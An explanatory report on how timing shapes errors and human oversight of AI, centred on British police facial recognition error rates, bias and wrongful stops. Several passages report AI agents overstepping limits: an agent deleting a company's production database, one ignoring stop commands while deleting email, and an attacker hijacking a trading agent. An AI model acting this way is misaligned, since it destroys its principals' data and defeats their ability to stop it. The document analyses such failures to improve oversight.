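# Live and retrospective use of AI systems: how timing changes errors, correction and oversight

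## What "live" and "retrospective" mean, and the three delays involved

In live use, an AI system processes events as they happen, and its outputs prompt action within seconds or minutes. In retrospective use, it processes recordings of events afterwards, and there is time to examine its outputs before anyone acts. The same software can often do both. The timing affects how much harm an error causes and whether anyone can catch it.

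Police forces, for example, use face recognition both live and retrospectively. The software compares two images of faces, gives the pair a similarity score and reports a possible match if the score passes a set level, the match threshold. In live use in Britain, cameras film people passing through a public place and the software compares each face with a watchlist, a limited set of people the police are looking for (Home Office factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition*, 2025). A possible match sets off an alert, and an officer on the street has to decide quickly what to do, because the person is walking away.

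In the retrospective version, an investigator starts with an image from, say, last month's CCTV and searches it against a large reference database of known faces. British forces use the photographs officers take when they arrest people. A trained operator reviews the results and passes any match that seems right to an investigating officer, who weighs it with the other evidence. Forces run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database.

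In Britain, police officers in South Wales and Gwent can photograph a person they have stopped and run a facial recognition search from a phone. This fits neither description, and INCLO's *Types of FRT*, a guide from an international network of civil liberties organisations, classes it as "near real-time" use. The search returns a list of candidates, as a retrospective one does, but the person is in front of the officer while it runs. "Live" and "retrospective" each describe both the age of the material and the speed of what follows, and the two do not always go together.

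### Three separate delays

It helps to measure three delays instead. Time to output is the delay between an event and the system's output about it. Time to action is the delay between that output and its first effect on the world. Time to correction is the delay between a wrong action and somebody stopping or correcting it.

For a live camera, the "event" is a face passing the lens, not the offence. One alert led the Metropolitan Police to a man wanted for offences including an indecent assault in 2017. The system produced the alert as he walked past, years after the assault.

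A search of recorded images can have a long time to action, because an investigation may take weeks, but the technology does not guarantee a long delay. In one case cited by the Home Office, several men forced their way into a vulnerable woman's home. A retrospective search produced an identification within 10 minutes, and police arrested a man within 24 hours. Since October 2025 the Metropolitan Police has also used retrospective searches to identify repeat offenders in crime hotspots. The College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition as an intelligence-led approach to tackling crime hotspots* (2026) describes the aim as "timely, targeted enforcement" and lists the practice as untested.

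A long time to action also does not guarantee a quick correction. Police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for suspected cheque fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges only the following year, once he had shown that he was not at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). In content moderation, the time to action is often close to zero but the time to correction is long. A classifier removes a post as soon as its author uploads it, and a moderator restores it days later on appeal.

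AI agents carry out tasks by running commands themselves, so almost no time may pass between output and action. The coding agent Cursor took about nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

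| Field | Example | Time to output | Time to action | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police face recognition | Search of a recorded image for a suspect | Minutes to weeks | Hours to weeks | Into the following year in the Kentucky case (ID Tech) |
| Automated trading | Typical program that sends orders to an exchange | Fractions of a second | Fractions of a second | Until somebody stops the program; completed trades may stand |
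| Content moderation | Typical automatic removal at upload, with a right of appeal | Seconds | Seconds | Days, if the author appeals |
| AI agents | The PocketOS deletion | Seconds | Seconds | More than 30 hours (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) |

### Review before action and review after action

In review before action, a person or program must approve an output before it takes effect. In review after action, somebody checks the output once it has taken effect, through an audit, an appeal or the system's logs. Live use can include review before action. A British officer who receives a live alert must still form reasonable grounds for an arrest, though the officer may have only moments to do so. A retrospective search allows far more time, but the operator and the investigator may still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little independent checking.

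A delay is useful only if somebody checks the output during it. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly reported AI failures by what went wrong between the system and the people around it. In one, an attacker gained access to the dashboard of a cryptocurrency trading agent and got the agent to move funds. The instructions sat in a queue, which left a gap between output and action, but nobody saw them until about $106,200 had left the wallet.

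Review after action has a different weakness, which is that it can come too late to prevent harm. In another incident in the collection, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request phrased as routine administration. The export required no approval and was logged only after the data had gone. Such a log can help the firm work out what happened, but it cannot bring the records back. In the PocketOS case, however, the database was recovered, as Abdelwahab reported for the company's cloud provider, Railway. Railway then widened its policy of holding deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. This gives the process a time to action, which it had lacked, without changing the AI model.

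### How long an intervention may take

Safety engineers have a condition for whether an intervention can work at all:

detection time + decision time + intervention time < time until serious harm

All four intervals start from the same fault, and the three on the left follow one another. In road vehicles, the limit on the right is the fault tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) explains that the international standard ISO 26262 defines this interval as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. A car's electronics must detect the fault and reach a safe state within that time. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) divides this work into only detection and reaction, because no person has to make a decision. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems*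 (2020) applies the same timeline to software in networks of connected devices.

Chemical plants and refineries have a close equivalent, process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not operate. Here people are often part of the response. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, describe an operator who must detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act within the process safety time. They estimate that time by dividing the difference between the alarm level and the danger level by how fast the plant is moving from one to the other.

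Akintoye and Harrow describe a gas compressor with an alarm at 80°C and a design limit of 120°C. If the temperature rose by 4°C a minute (an invented figure), the operator would have 10 minutes before it reached the limit. The industry guidance they cite recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes for a person to respond to a safety alarm. In all three scenarios they simulated for a para-xylene plant, the available time fell well short of this, and they concluded that an alarm to the operator would not be an effective safeguard. They measure the available time from the alarm, so any time during which the fault went unnoticed has already been lost. The 20 to 30 minutes applies to control rooms and would be wrong for a police officer or a moderator, but the same comparison between the time available and the time a person needs to respond can be made for AI systems.

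Any term on the left can make an intervention fail by itself. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, a level sensor failed, so the operator never got the alarm. A separate automatic switch failed too, and the tank overflowed and exploded. With AI agents, the last term is sometimes the one that causes the failure. Wang and colleagues describe an alignment director at Meta who watched an agent begin to mass-delete her email. She noticed at once and knew what she wanted, but the agent ignored the stop commands from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 messages.

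Their categories match the terms of the condition fairly well. They found 152 incidents in which an error went undetected before it affected later actions or people, 60 in which people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 42 in which somebody tried to stop the system or hand over to a human and failed. An incident can fall under more than one category. Fifty-four of those 60 involved systems that took the lead and acted with little human involvement. The counts cover only incidents that reached the press and public databases, so we can't use them to judge how common each failure is.

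Overseers also need more than time to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, includes whether the overseer has the authority and skill to step in, and whether a suitable intervention exists in the situation. Where people are too slow, one remedy is to act without waiting for their decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that automated limits can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the underlying problem.

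### A simple model of harm

Meeting the time condition prevents the serious harm. For errors that do get through, a short formula helps to compare one arrangement with another:

H = N × e × (A + R)

H is the expected harm over some period, and N is the number of outputs in that period. The error rate, e, is the share of outputs that are wrong and still take effect. A is the harm that builds up from one error until somebody corrects it, and R is the harm from that error that even immediate correction cannot remove. If the harm builds up steadily, A equals h × T, where h is the harm per hour and T is the time to correction in hours. For a man in jail on a false match, A grows with every night he spends there, while R might include a job he lost on the first morning.

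Suppose a bank's software flags 1,000 accounts a month for freezing. (All figures are invented.) A clerk checks each flag for two minutes before the freeze goes through, and 4% of the flags end in a wrongful freeze. The same clerks hear appeals, each of which takes 10 hours. Each hour without the account costs a customer $5, and each wrongful freeze causes another $20 of damage that reopening the account does not undo. The monthly harm is 1,000 × 0.04 × (5 × 10 + 20), or $2,800.

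The bank now tells its clerks to spend ten minutes on each flag. Wrongful freezes fall by half, to 2%, but the clerks have less time for appeals, which take 30 hours as a result. The total harm rises from $2,800 to 1,000 × 0.02 × (5 × 30 + 20), or $3,400, because each remaining error does $170 of damage instead of $70. The slower check would reduce the total harm only if the bank kept appeals under 24 hours.

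The result depends heavily on R. If each wrongful freeze did $200 of lasting damage instead of $20, the quick check would cost $10,000 and the slow one $7,000. Taking longer to check before acting helps most when correction can repair little of the harm. When the harm mainly builds up hour by hour, a fast appeal may do more good than a more careful first check.

The formula leaves out the harm caused by delaying correct outputs. While the clerk spends ten minutes checking a flag, a real thief may be emptying the account. South Wales Police used live face recognition to find a missing 14-year-old girl at risk of sexual exploitation, and a week of careful review would have prolonged that risk.

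### Independent errors and repeated errors

N × e is an average, and two systems with the same average can fail in very different ways. Some errors are independent, such as those caused by a blurred frame or a chance resemblance. Others come from a single defect that produces the same wrong output whenever the same conditions return, until somebody stops it. Wang and colleagues give an example of such a defect from Lovable, a service whose agent builds applications for its users. The agent wrote a login check with the logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications were released with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

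Delay does much more harm when an error repeats. Suppose a defect produces r wrong actions an hour, each doing h of harm an hour until somebody fixes the defect after T hours. The accumulated harm is r × h × T² ÷ 2. Doubling the time quadruples the harm, because there are twice as many wrong actions and each stands for twice as long on average. At 100 wrong actions an hour and $5 of harm an hour for each, a defect that runs for 10 hours does $25,000 of damage, and one that runs for 20 hours does $100,000. Any lasting harm, R, is additional and only doubles when the time doubles.

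Safety engineers make a similar distinction between random hardware failures and systematic failures, which have a fixed cause in the design. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* notes that duplicating a part helps little against a systematic failure, because both parts would behave in the same faulty way. The parallel with AI is loose, but it is a reason to be cautious about using a second copy of a model to check the first.

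Retrospective use has an advantage when a defect spoils a whole batch of archive searches. If an operator notices before anyone has acted on the results, the police can fix the defect and run the batch again, though this takes some time. In live use, the early outputs have already had their effects by the time an operator notices the defect.

Spot checks after the event are also much better at catching repeated errors than independent ones. If one defect spoils 5% of outputs, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one bad case, and a checker who recognises it and traces the cause can stop all the rest. If the 5% were independent errors, the same 60 checks would find about three and leave the rest uncorrected.

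## How many false matches live and recorded face searches produce, and who bears them

A live search compares thousands of passers-by with a short list of wanted people, while a recorded search compares one face with millions on file. Both can pick out the wrong person, but they differ in how many errors they produce and who suffers from them.

### How each search works

Live and recorded face searches calculate similarity scores in the same way. According to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, software finds the face in an image, converts its features into a set of numbers and compares these with the numbers for each face on file.

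British Transport Police tried live facial recognition cameras at London stations in 2026. The force draws up its watchlist before a deployment. The software uses only the best match on the list for each passer-by. If that match scores too low to set off an alert, the software immediately deletes the passer-by's face data.

In a recorded search, an operator submits one picture of an unknown person, called the probe image. The software returns the highest-scoring faces in the reference database as a ranked list of candidates. The police can shorten the list by setting a maximum number of candidates, a match threshold, or both. Without a threshold, the list is always full, so if the person is not in the database, the search returns a full list of wrong candidates.

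### How to count the errors

The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people who are on file that return the right person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not on file that still return a match above the threshold. In live use, each walk past the camera counts as one search. A higher threshold lowers both rates, so the police get fewer wrong matches but miss more people who are on file.

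FPIR counts a search as one error whether it returns one wrong face or fifty. It also leaves out any wrong people listed alongside the right person, though an operator could still pick one of them.

The rate also depends on how many faces are on file, because each one is another chance of a resemblance. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) uses this rule:

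FPIR(c × N, T) ≈ c × FPIR(N, T)

If the match threshold stays the same, a watchlist ten times as long gives about ten times as many false alerts. This holds only while the share of passers-by who trigger a false alert is small, because someone who resembles two people on the list still counts as one false alert, and the share cannot exceed 100%.

### Two laboratory tests on the same volunteers

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested one live system and one retrospective system on the same collection of images and video. It had gathered the material in 2022 for an earlier study of software from the company NEC (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). The collection included 401 volunteers, who were police cadets and people from acting and extras agencies. The laboratory added about 180,000 custody photographs of some 116,000 other people, with equal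 numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and White people.

For the live test, the volunteers walked past police cameras about ten times each during five real deployments in London and Cardiff. The laboratory ran the recordings through the Corsight software in 2026, so the test of the live system was retrospective. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the software recognised volunteers on 89% of their walks. With the volunteers' own photographs removed from the watchlist of 180,000 images, the software gave seven false alerts in nearly 4,000 walks, or about 1 in 570. Under the scaling rule, a watchlist of 18,000 would give about 1 in 5,700.

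This estimate is rough because only three people set off the seven alerts, and the measured rate of 0.17% has a standard error of 0.13 percentage points.

For recorded images, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, which British forces use to search the Police National Database. At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no false matches and found 91.9% of the people on file. At 0.8, it found 99.0% of them, but 2.7% of the searches for people not on file returned a false match. This rate was 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. It was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so ethnicity alone does not explain the pattern. The rate also varied with age and was 0.1% for people aged 42 and over.

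The figure for White subjects has a standard error as large as the figure itself, as it would if only one volunteer had been falsely matched. The exact ratio between the groups therefore deserves little weight, but the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The shared material allows a rough comparison between live and recorded searches. With 180,000 images on file, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.17% for the live search (Corsight, at a threshold of 55) and 0.2% for the recorded search (Cognitec, at a threshold of 0.85). The recorded search found more of the right people (97.4%, against 89%), as expected, because it used clear photographs instead of video of people walking. Both the algorithms and the images differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of live use. But it gives no sign that a live search is more prone to false matches when the file is the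 same size.

### Few wanted people in a large crowd

Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera that performs as Corsight did, with 18,000 images on the watchlist, and 20 of those people are on it. The system should correctly flag about 18 of them and miss two. It should also wrongly flag about 1 in 5,700 of the other 99,980 people, producing about 18 false alerts. Even at this low rate of false alerts per passer-by, about half of all alerts would be wrong.

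If 200 of the people were on the list, the same software would produce 178 true alerts and still about 18 false ones, so 9% of the alerts would be wrong. With only two wanted people in the crowd, about 91% would be wrong.

### From 180,000 images to 19 million

The laboratory searched about 180,000 images with Cognitec's software. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test puts the national collection that police search at about 19 million custody images, roughly 106 times as many. Under the linear rule, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) rises in proportion to the number of images searched. At a threshold of 0.8, that would turn an FPIR of 2.7% into 285%, which is impossible because the rate cannot exceed 100%.

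A substitute needs some assumptions. Suppose that each block of 180,000 images has the same chance of producing a false match for any given probe, independently of the other blocks. A search then avoids a false match only if it avoids one in every block, which gives:

FPIR(c × N, T) = 1 − (1 − FPIR(N, T))^c

| Threshold | TPIR in the test | FPIR in the test | FPIR at 19 million, linear rule | FPIR at 19 million, independent blocks |
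|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | None observed | No estimate | No estimate |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 21% | 19% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 285% | 94% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1,383% | Almost 100% |

The figures in the last column are probably too high because they assume that every probe is equally likely to produce a false match, which is inconsistent with the test results. If we apply the formula to each ethnic group separately at 0.8, it gives about 4% for White subjects and about 99% for both Asian and Black subjects. The average of the three is about two-thirds, which is lower than the 94% in the column.

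The mix of people on file also affects the rate, because most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image. White people made up a third of the laboratory's custody photographs but about 82% of the arrests it used for comparison. If the national database resembles the arrests, the real rate would be higher than this estimate for White people and lower for the other groups.

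The test found no false matches at 0.9 in 3,914 searches, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.08% (at 95% confidence), which would become nearly 8% with 19 million images. The real uncertainty is greater because the searches used pictures of only 401 people.

Forces run about 25,000 searches a month. If half of those were for people not on file, even the 19% in the table would mean about 2,400 searches a month that returned only wrong people.

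### What the police have counted on the street

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 10 false alerts from more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. POST puts total alerts at 2,077. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each of this year's deployments. The force's 2026 figures in the table below are sums of the rows in that list, a few of which do not quite add up.

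British Transport Police had much less success, with one false alert and no true ones from over 330,000 faces scanned by June 2026, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the technology. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) later put the total at more than 500,000 faces, still with one false match and with no arrests directly from the cameras. Big Brother Watch (2023) describes an older example, a deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020.

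| Deployments | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | About 1 in 300,000 | 0.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, January to 16 October 2026 | About 4.65 million | About 2,880 | 17 | About 1 in 270,000 | 0.6% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | About 1 in 330,000 | 100% |
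| Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | About 1 in 1,200 | 88% |

The Met and British Transport Police had almost the same rate of false alerts per face scanned, though a rate based on one false alert is very uncertain. The proportions of their alerts that were false were near opposite extremes. The Met had about one true alert for every 1,500 faces, and at that rate the stations would have produced over 200 true alerts. Either very few people on the transport force's watchlist passed the cameras, or the system missed them.

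The Met's rate is also far below the laboratory's 1 in 5,700, and about 50 times lower than the 1 in 6,000 that the force was quoting in 2023, according to Big Brother Watch. Several differences probably explain this. The Met does not use Corsight, and thresholds on different systems are not comparable. Even small changes in threshold have a large effect, and raising Corsight's by 3.5 points roughly halves the false alerts. The laboratory had asked its volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, whereas many people in a real crowd look down or walk behind somebody else. A poor view of a face tends to lower all its scores, which prevents false alerts as well as true ones. The laboratory's groups were also deliberately balanced, so a street with a different mix of people will have a different rate. It is hard to say how much each of these contributes.

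Field counts cannot give a true positive rate, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past without an alert. In the laboratory's test, staff could measure the rate only because they had logged every volunteer's walk, and it varied from 84% to 93% between deployments.

The other gap concerns alerts that officers never resolved, perhaps because the person had disappeared into the crowd. The Met's list for 2026 has separate columns for unconfirmed true and unconfirmed false alerts, with about 50 alerts in the first and none in the second. If all 50 were false, the number of false alerts would rise from 17 to about 67. The rate would still be low, at about 1 in 70,000, but the Met's count is the most favourable reading of its data.

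### Who bears a false match

In live use, a false alert affects the passer-by who is wrongly matched. Of the ten people in the Met's count, officers did not stop four and spoke to the other six for under five minutes. A false alert can also affect the person on the watchlist, whom the police may wrongly record as having been at the location.

In a recorded search, a false match directly affects somebody in the reference database, not the unknown person in the picture. The person matched may become a suspect in a crime in a town they have never visited. They do not know that the search took place. Avoiding cameras would not prevent this, because the police compare a photograph from an earlier arrest with every new probe image. At 25,000 searches a month, that is about 300,000 comparisons a year for each person on file. When an officer photographs somebody in the street and searches from a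 phone, the person photographed bears the risk.

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force called this a very small sample and said that the imbalances were not statistically significant. Whether they are depends on the share of passers-by who were Black. If false alerts fell at random on passers-by, eight or more out of ten would involve Black people about 5% of the time in a crowd that was half Black, and about 1% of the time in a crowd that was 40% Black. Ten cases are too few to measure the size of any bias, but the result would be surprising in most crowds. The algorithm would not necessarily be the cause, since a watchlist with many Black people on it also makes false alerts for Black passers-by more likely.

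The Corsight test gives some support to the concern. At a threshold of 55, it produced too few false alerts to compare groups. At 50, the false alert rate for Black women would be about 1 in 375 with a watchlist of 18,000. College of Policing guidance suggests that the rate should be below 1 in 1,000 in most live operations.

For recorded searches, the laboratory also estimated who would appear at the top of the list when the person sought was not on file. It used a Cognitec threshold of 0.7 and assumed that the people sought had the same ethnic and gender mix as people arrested. White men would then be about 69% of the people sought but only 29% of the false top candidates, while Asian men would be 7% of the people sought and 27% of the false top candidates. If equal numbers were sought from each group, Black women would be 37% of the false top candidates, compared with 9% under the arrest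 mix. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people sought can affect these shares more than the algorithm's bias does.

### Why later review encourages a lower threshold

If a person will check every result, there is good reason to set the threshold low, because an operator can dismiss a wrong candidate in a few moments but nobody will ever see a lead that the search misses. This reasoning is weaker in live use, where officers must assess each alert while the person is walking away, and a wrong alert can lead straight to a stop.

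In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a review by the laboratory that the national search was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but lasted only a month. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, which draws on council documents they obtained, forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads". The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

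At today's 25,000 searches a month, this would be a difference of 10,500 searches. In the laboratory, raising Cognitec's threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of the true matches, which suggests that most of the results the police lost were wrong. But the volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed. A blurred CCTV image lowers the right person's score too, so the police may have lost many more true matches than the laboratory test suggests. The forces' complaint may therefore have been partly justified, but confirming this would require a count of the right and wrong matches among the lost results.

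The 56% is also a check on the estimates for 19 million images. If the police had used a threshold of 0.8, and the table's 99% TPIR and 94% FPIR had held, at least 94% of searches would have returned somebody, but only 56% did. Either the threshold was higher, the real images scored lower, or the estimate is too pessimistic.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the police now use. According to the Home Office summary, the search at its operational setting finds the right person, if on file, more than 99% of the time. In the laboratory's results, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) reaches that level only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, which suggests that the police use a threshold in that range.

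The Home Office relies on the operator and the investigating officer to check each match, and it treats the results as intelligence, not evidence. These safeguards reduce the number of people who come under investigation, but that number still depends on how many wrong candidates reach the reviewers. Suppose reviewers wrongly accept one false list in 200 (an invented figure). With 2,400 false lists a month, 12 people would wrongly become suspects, and with 240, about one would. Review and a strict threshold both reduce the same error, so the police lose some of the benefit of review when they use it to justify a lower threshold.

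The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

### The replacement algorithm

Some of the problem is old software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says that Cognitec is now on version 5.9 and that, according to the company, upgrades since 5.5 have improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias. The Home Office chose another supplier, and its *Summary* (2025) of a separate test names an Idemia algorithm for a new national service. In November 2026 the department announced in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces could start using a new retrospective algorithm the following year,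 and described it as "highly accurate and without bias". The announcement does not name the algorithm, but it is presumably Idemia's.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same photographs as the Cognitec test and reported much better results. The lowest score for a right match was 3981 and the highest for a wrong one was 3051, so any threshold between the two gave no errors of either kind for any group. Lower thresholds produced false matches. At a threshold of 2010, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 5% overall, 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, though the differences by ethnicity and gender were not statistically significant. The claim that the algorithm is "without bias" has therefore been shown to be true only at some thresholds.

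This test also used about 180,000 images. Idemia's false matches halved with roughly every 145-point increase in the threshold between 1860 and 2343. If that trend continued, a threshold of 3500 would give an FPIR of around 0.4% with 19 million images. The estimate goes well beyond the measured range, but it suggests that the new algorithm would still work well on the full database, at least with photographs as good as the volunteers'.

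CCTV pictures are often worse, and if this lowers the scores of correct matches to below 3500, the police will again lose leads. The Home Office plans to recommend settings based on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and says the police can consider changing them later as "a matter of operational policy". Forces that find the new setting too strict could therefore ask for a lower one, as they did in 2024.

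## What human checks on a face match catch

Police rely on people to catch the software's mistakes. These people have far more time to check a retrospective match than a live alert, but in the known cases the extra time often did not lead to better checks. A live stop usually ends with a quick identity check. After a retrospective match, police have sometimes arrested someone with no evidence except a resemblance between pictures.

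### From match to arrest

*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes how the Met planned to check live matches in its early trials. After an alert, an officer in a control room compares the camera image with the watchlist photograph. If the officer thinks the match is more likely right than wrong, colleagues on the street get a description by radio, find the person and ask for proof of identity. They may look at a document or use a portable fingerprint scanner. They decide whether to make an arrest only after this identity check.

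After a retrospective search, the operator and the investigator should both assess the match before anyone makes an arrest. In the United States, a judge often has to approve a warrant as well. In principle, that gives three people days or weeks to catch a wrong match.

Retrospective searches have no equivalent to the identity check that ends a live stop. On the street, officers need to know whether a passer-by is the person named on the watchlist, and a passport can settle that. After a retrospective search, the police already know the name of the person in their file, but they need to know whether that person committed the crime, which a passport can't show.

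### What stops a false live alert

The BBC reported that none of the Met's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 led to an arrest. In the four cases where officers stopped nobody, they may have rejected the match or lost sight of the person. Officers therefore caught at most four of the ten errors before a stop, and caught the rest through a short conversation on the street. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) report 12 false alerts from January to 10 October 2025, four of which led to no contact. Many of these are presumably the same incidents.

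The street check can also take much longer. Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, walked past the Met's cameras near London Bridge on 23 February 2024. The software matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist because of a court warrant for his arrest. The officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned Thompson, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. They let him go after seeing his passport photograph on his phone and considering the police record on his brother. Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* puts the stop at almost 30 minutes. The Met later agreed to pay him a settlement, though the High Court rejected his challenge to the force's revised policy.

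The passport and the police record could settle a case of two brothers because they contained facts other than the brothers' resemblance. Comparing photographs alone was unlikely to settle it.

The officers' doubts did not prevent the stop, and the Met's present policy, dating from September 2024, still favours stopping people. Officers must not stop someone automatically after an alert, but the "general expectation" is that they will speak to the person. An alert alone does not justify an arrest, search or detention. Officers therefore face the stricter test after the first contact, which is consistent with the Met's results of a few mistaken stops and no mistaken arrests.

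This arrangement depends on the innocent person's cooperation. Someone who has no identity document or prefers not to answer may wait longer. According to Computer Weekly, the academics Yeung and Li argue in a 2025 paper that an alert alone does not give the police reasonable suspicion, so the person need not cooperate. Thompson's experience suggests that refusing can have bad consequences.

### How officers judged alerts in the early trials

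Fussey and Murray watched six of the Met's trials from start to finish between June 2018 and February 2019. The software was older and the match threshold lower than today's, so the error rates they found are weak evidence about current systems. Their record of how officers behaved is more useful. The table combines their lists of alerts, leaving out four alerts that they excluded, for example because no officers were yet in place to respond.

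| Trials | Alerts | Officers rejected the match | Officers lost the person | Officers stopped the wrong person | Officers stopped the right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford (two) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Soho (two) | 14 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Romford (two) | 23 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| All six | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Officers judged 26 of the 42 alerts credible enough to act on and rejected the other 16. They found 22 of the 26 people, and 14 of those 22 were the wrong person. If all 16 rejected matches were also wrong, officers caught 16 of 30 errors, or slightly more than half, by comparing the pictures.

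Even that may be generous, because officers sometimes doubted correct matches. In Soho, staff in the van were beginning to conclude that a man's age was too different for a match when they learned that a colleague had already stopped him and confirmed he was wanted. Some of the people officers let walk past may also have been wanted.

Tony Thompson's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (2019) gave the error rate as 81%. The errors counted include 20 alerts that officers rejected or could not follow up, and nobody checked those people's identities. When officers did check someone's identity, it was the wrong person 64% of the time.

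At Stratford, officers accepted all five alerts, and all five were wrong. They first rejected a match midway through the third trial and did so regularly afterwards. In two of the early briefings, officers heard that the software was very accurate or even "100% effective", but also that they should never rely on an alert alone. Experience probably made them more sceptical, although the locations, watchlists and equipment also changed.

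There is some evidence that more time would have helped. At Stratford, the street officers stood so close to the cameras that a matched person walked past them within seconds. In Soho, the radio and tablets failed, so an officer in the van ran after a man and stopped the wrong person. Somebody who later compared the two pictures without time pressure found important differences.

However, officers did not always wait for the review to finish. Control-room staff sometimes radioed a description while they were still deciding whether the match was credible, partly to gain time to think. Every time they did so, officers tried to stop the person. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene", and Computer Weekly classes it as automation bias. But the officers may have been afraid of losing a wanted person in the crowd. Researchers cannot separate these explanations by observation. They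 need a controlled experiment in which people judge the same pairs of faces with and without the software's result.

The Met also tried a second reviewer in Romford, where officers on the street received alerts on handheld devices that also displayed candidates below the match threshold. These officers frequently overruled decisions not to stop someone, but never a decision to stop. In the final trial they made the deciding choice at least five times, and were right twice and wrong three times. One of the people they wrongly stopped was a 14-year-old schoolboy. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street before the control room rejected the match.

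A second reviewer reduces mistaken stops only if both reviewers have to agree. Suppose, using an invented figure, that two officers each independently reject half of all wrong matches. If both must accept a match before a stop, a quarter of wrong matches lead to one. If either officer can order the stop, three-quarters do, compared with half when one officer decides alone.

### Two retrospective matches that led to arrests

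Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer of South Asian heritage, while he was working at his parents' home in Southampton, for a £3,000 burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. *Automated facial recognition software*, a note from his barrister's chambers, Doughty Street Chambers, dates the arrest to 8 January 2026. Thames Valley Police had matched CCTV footage of the burglar with a custody photograph of Choudhury, who had never been to Milton Keynes. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary 100 miles away* that police held him for nearly 10 hours.

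The investigating officers could have caught the error when they compared the pictures themselves, but they decided the pictures matched. Choudhury says the burglar looked about 18 and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. The police had taken Choudhury's custody photograph in 2021, when they wrongly arrested him, so the officers may have been comparing the burglar with a younger Choudhury.

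The police at his door could see what he looked like now, but they still arrested him. He also offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but they took him into custody. By his account, the officers who eventually interviewed him said they knew from the footage and his picture that he was not the suspect. If so, two sets of officers from the same force reached opposite conclusions from much the same images.

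Review after the arrest did little more. An officer told Choudhury that bias in the software might have contributed, but saw no need to raise the case for wider learning because the force was already reviewing face recognition at a strategic level. The police now have a second custody photograph of him, which he fears will lead to more false matches. He is claiming damages. The force has apologised for his distress but denies that the arrest was unlawful.

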